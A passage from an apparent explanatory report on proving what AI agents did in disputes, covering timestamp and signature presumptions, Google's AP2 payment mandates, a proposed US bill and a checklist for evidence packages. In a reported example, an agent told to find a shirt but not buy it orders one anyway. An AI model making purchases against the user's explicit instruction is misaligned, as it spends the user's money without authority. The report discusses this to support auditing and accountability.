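| Timestamp | presumption that the date and time are accurate and the data is intact | the operator dates its signed record |
| Electronic ledger | presumption that the entries are intact and in the right chronological order | the operator registers its records |

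A presumption shifts the burden of proof, so if the operator has a qualified timestamp from 14 September, the company has to show that the date is wrong.

A qualified signature or seal requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a provider that a national authority supervises and lists as trusted. An operator that generates its own Ed25519 key has neither, so its signatures carry no legal presumption, however strong the algorithm. The company would have to prove in another way that the key belonged to the operator. If the contract already contains the public key, it should also state that records that verify against that key count as the operator's own.

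The operator can still get a qualified timestamp for a record signed with its own key. The court would then presume that the signed record existed on the date in the timestamp, but not that the operator signed it.

The operator could backdate a record even with a qualified seal, because the presumption doesn't cover the date written in the record. It doesn't cover Keller's approval either.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

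In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider the instruction, and the payment service the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used a permission that the user granted weeks earlier, in which case the retailer never learned that the user had told the agent not to buy.

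Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to close this gap with signed authorisations called mandates. Its first version, published in September 2025, had three:

- An intent mandate sets out what the agent may buy without the user present, and within what limits.
- A cart mandate contains the exact goods and price. The merchant signs the offer and the user approves it.
- A payment mandate tells the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

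With the signed receipts that version 0.2 requires from the merchant and the payment processor, a court could follow the purchase from authorisation to charge. How much this would help the user depends on which mandate the retailer has:

| Retailer's evidence | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|
| cart mandate for the shirt | whether the user signed it personally and understood it |
| intent mandate for a shirt under $30 | whether these limits matched the user's instruction |
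| no mandate | whether the user authorised the purchase in some other way |

The intent mandate is the hardest case. The agent's software may have turned "find a shirt, but do not buy it" into permission to buy one, and the user may have approved the result without noticing. The signature would still be valid and the purchase within the approved limits. Luitel therefore wants the provider to keep the original request, so that an investigator can compare it with those limits. Even a correct mandate does not show whether a $29 shirt in the wrong size was a reasonable purchase.

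Who bears the loss depends on contracts, card network rules and consumer law, not on the protocol's signatures. For example, under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a record that someone used a payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the consumer authorised the payment.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It would generally require agents authorized to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would have NIST identify or develop standards for verifying that authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the retailer's and payment service's records.

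### What to hand over

Yamakawa uses the term "Evidence Pack" for a self-contained, signed package of records for regulators and auditors. In the payment dispute, such a package should contain:

1. **The records.** Include the original bytes, the records that link the disputed one to the latest checkpoint, and any payment order, policy file or salt needed to check a digest.
2. **The public keys and their source.** For each key, state where it came from and when, such as "Annex B of the contract, signed on 3 March 2026".
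3. **The specification.** Name the exact revision and include a copy with its test vectors, because Internet-Drafts change and expire.
4. **The verifier.** Include the program, its version, its settings and its full output. The author of the Futurium article recommends a second verifier that shares no code with the software that made the records.
5. **The timestamps and log proofs.** Add the certificates and revocation data needed to check them later.
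6. **Evidence from others.** This could be the bank's record of the payment and any approval that Keller signed.
7. **A statement of what was not recorded.** List the channels the software did not cover, the times when it was not running and the data the operator has deleted.

A party submitting signed records to a US federal court should add a certificate under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) or 902(14). Whoever assembles the package of files should also sign an index listing each file's digest, so that the recipient can tell if a file is missing or has changed.

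The operator's statement of what was not recorded might read:

```
The software recorded all calls to the payment tool from
1 to 30 September 2026, except on 9 September from 02:10 to
02:45 UTC, when it was not running. It did not record approvals
given by telephone or email. The operator deleted the agent's
prompts on 15 October 2026.
```

If the package contains no approval from Keller, the court can see from this statement that Keller may have approved the payment by telephone. The court can also ask why the operator deleted the prompts after the accountant questioned the payment.
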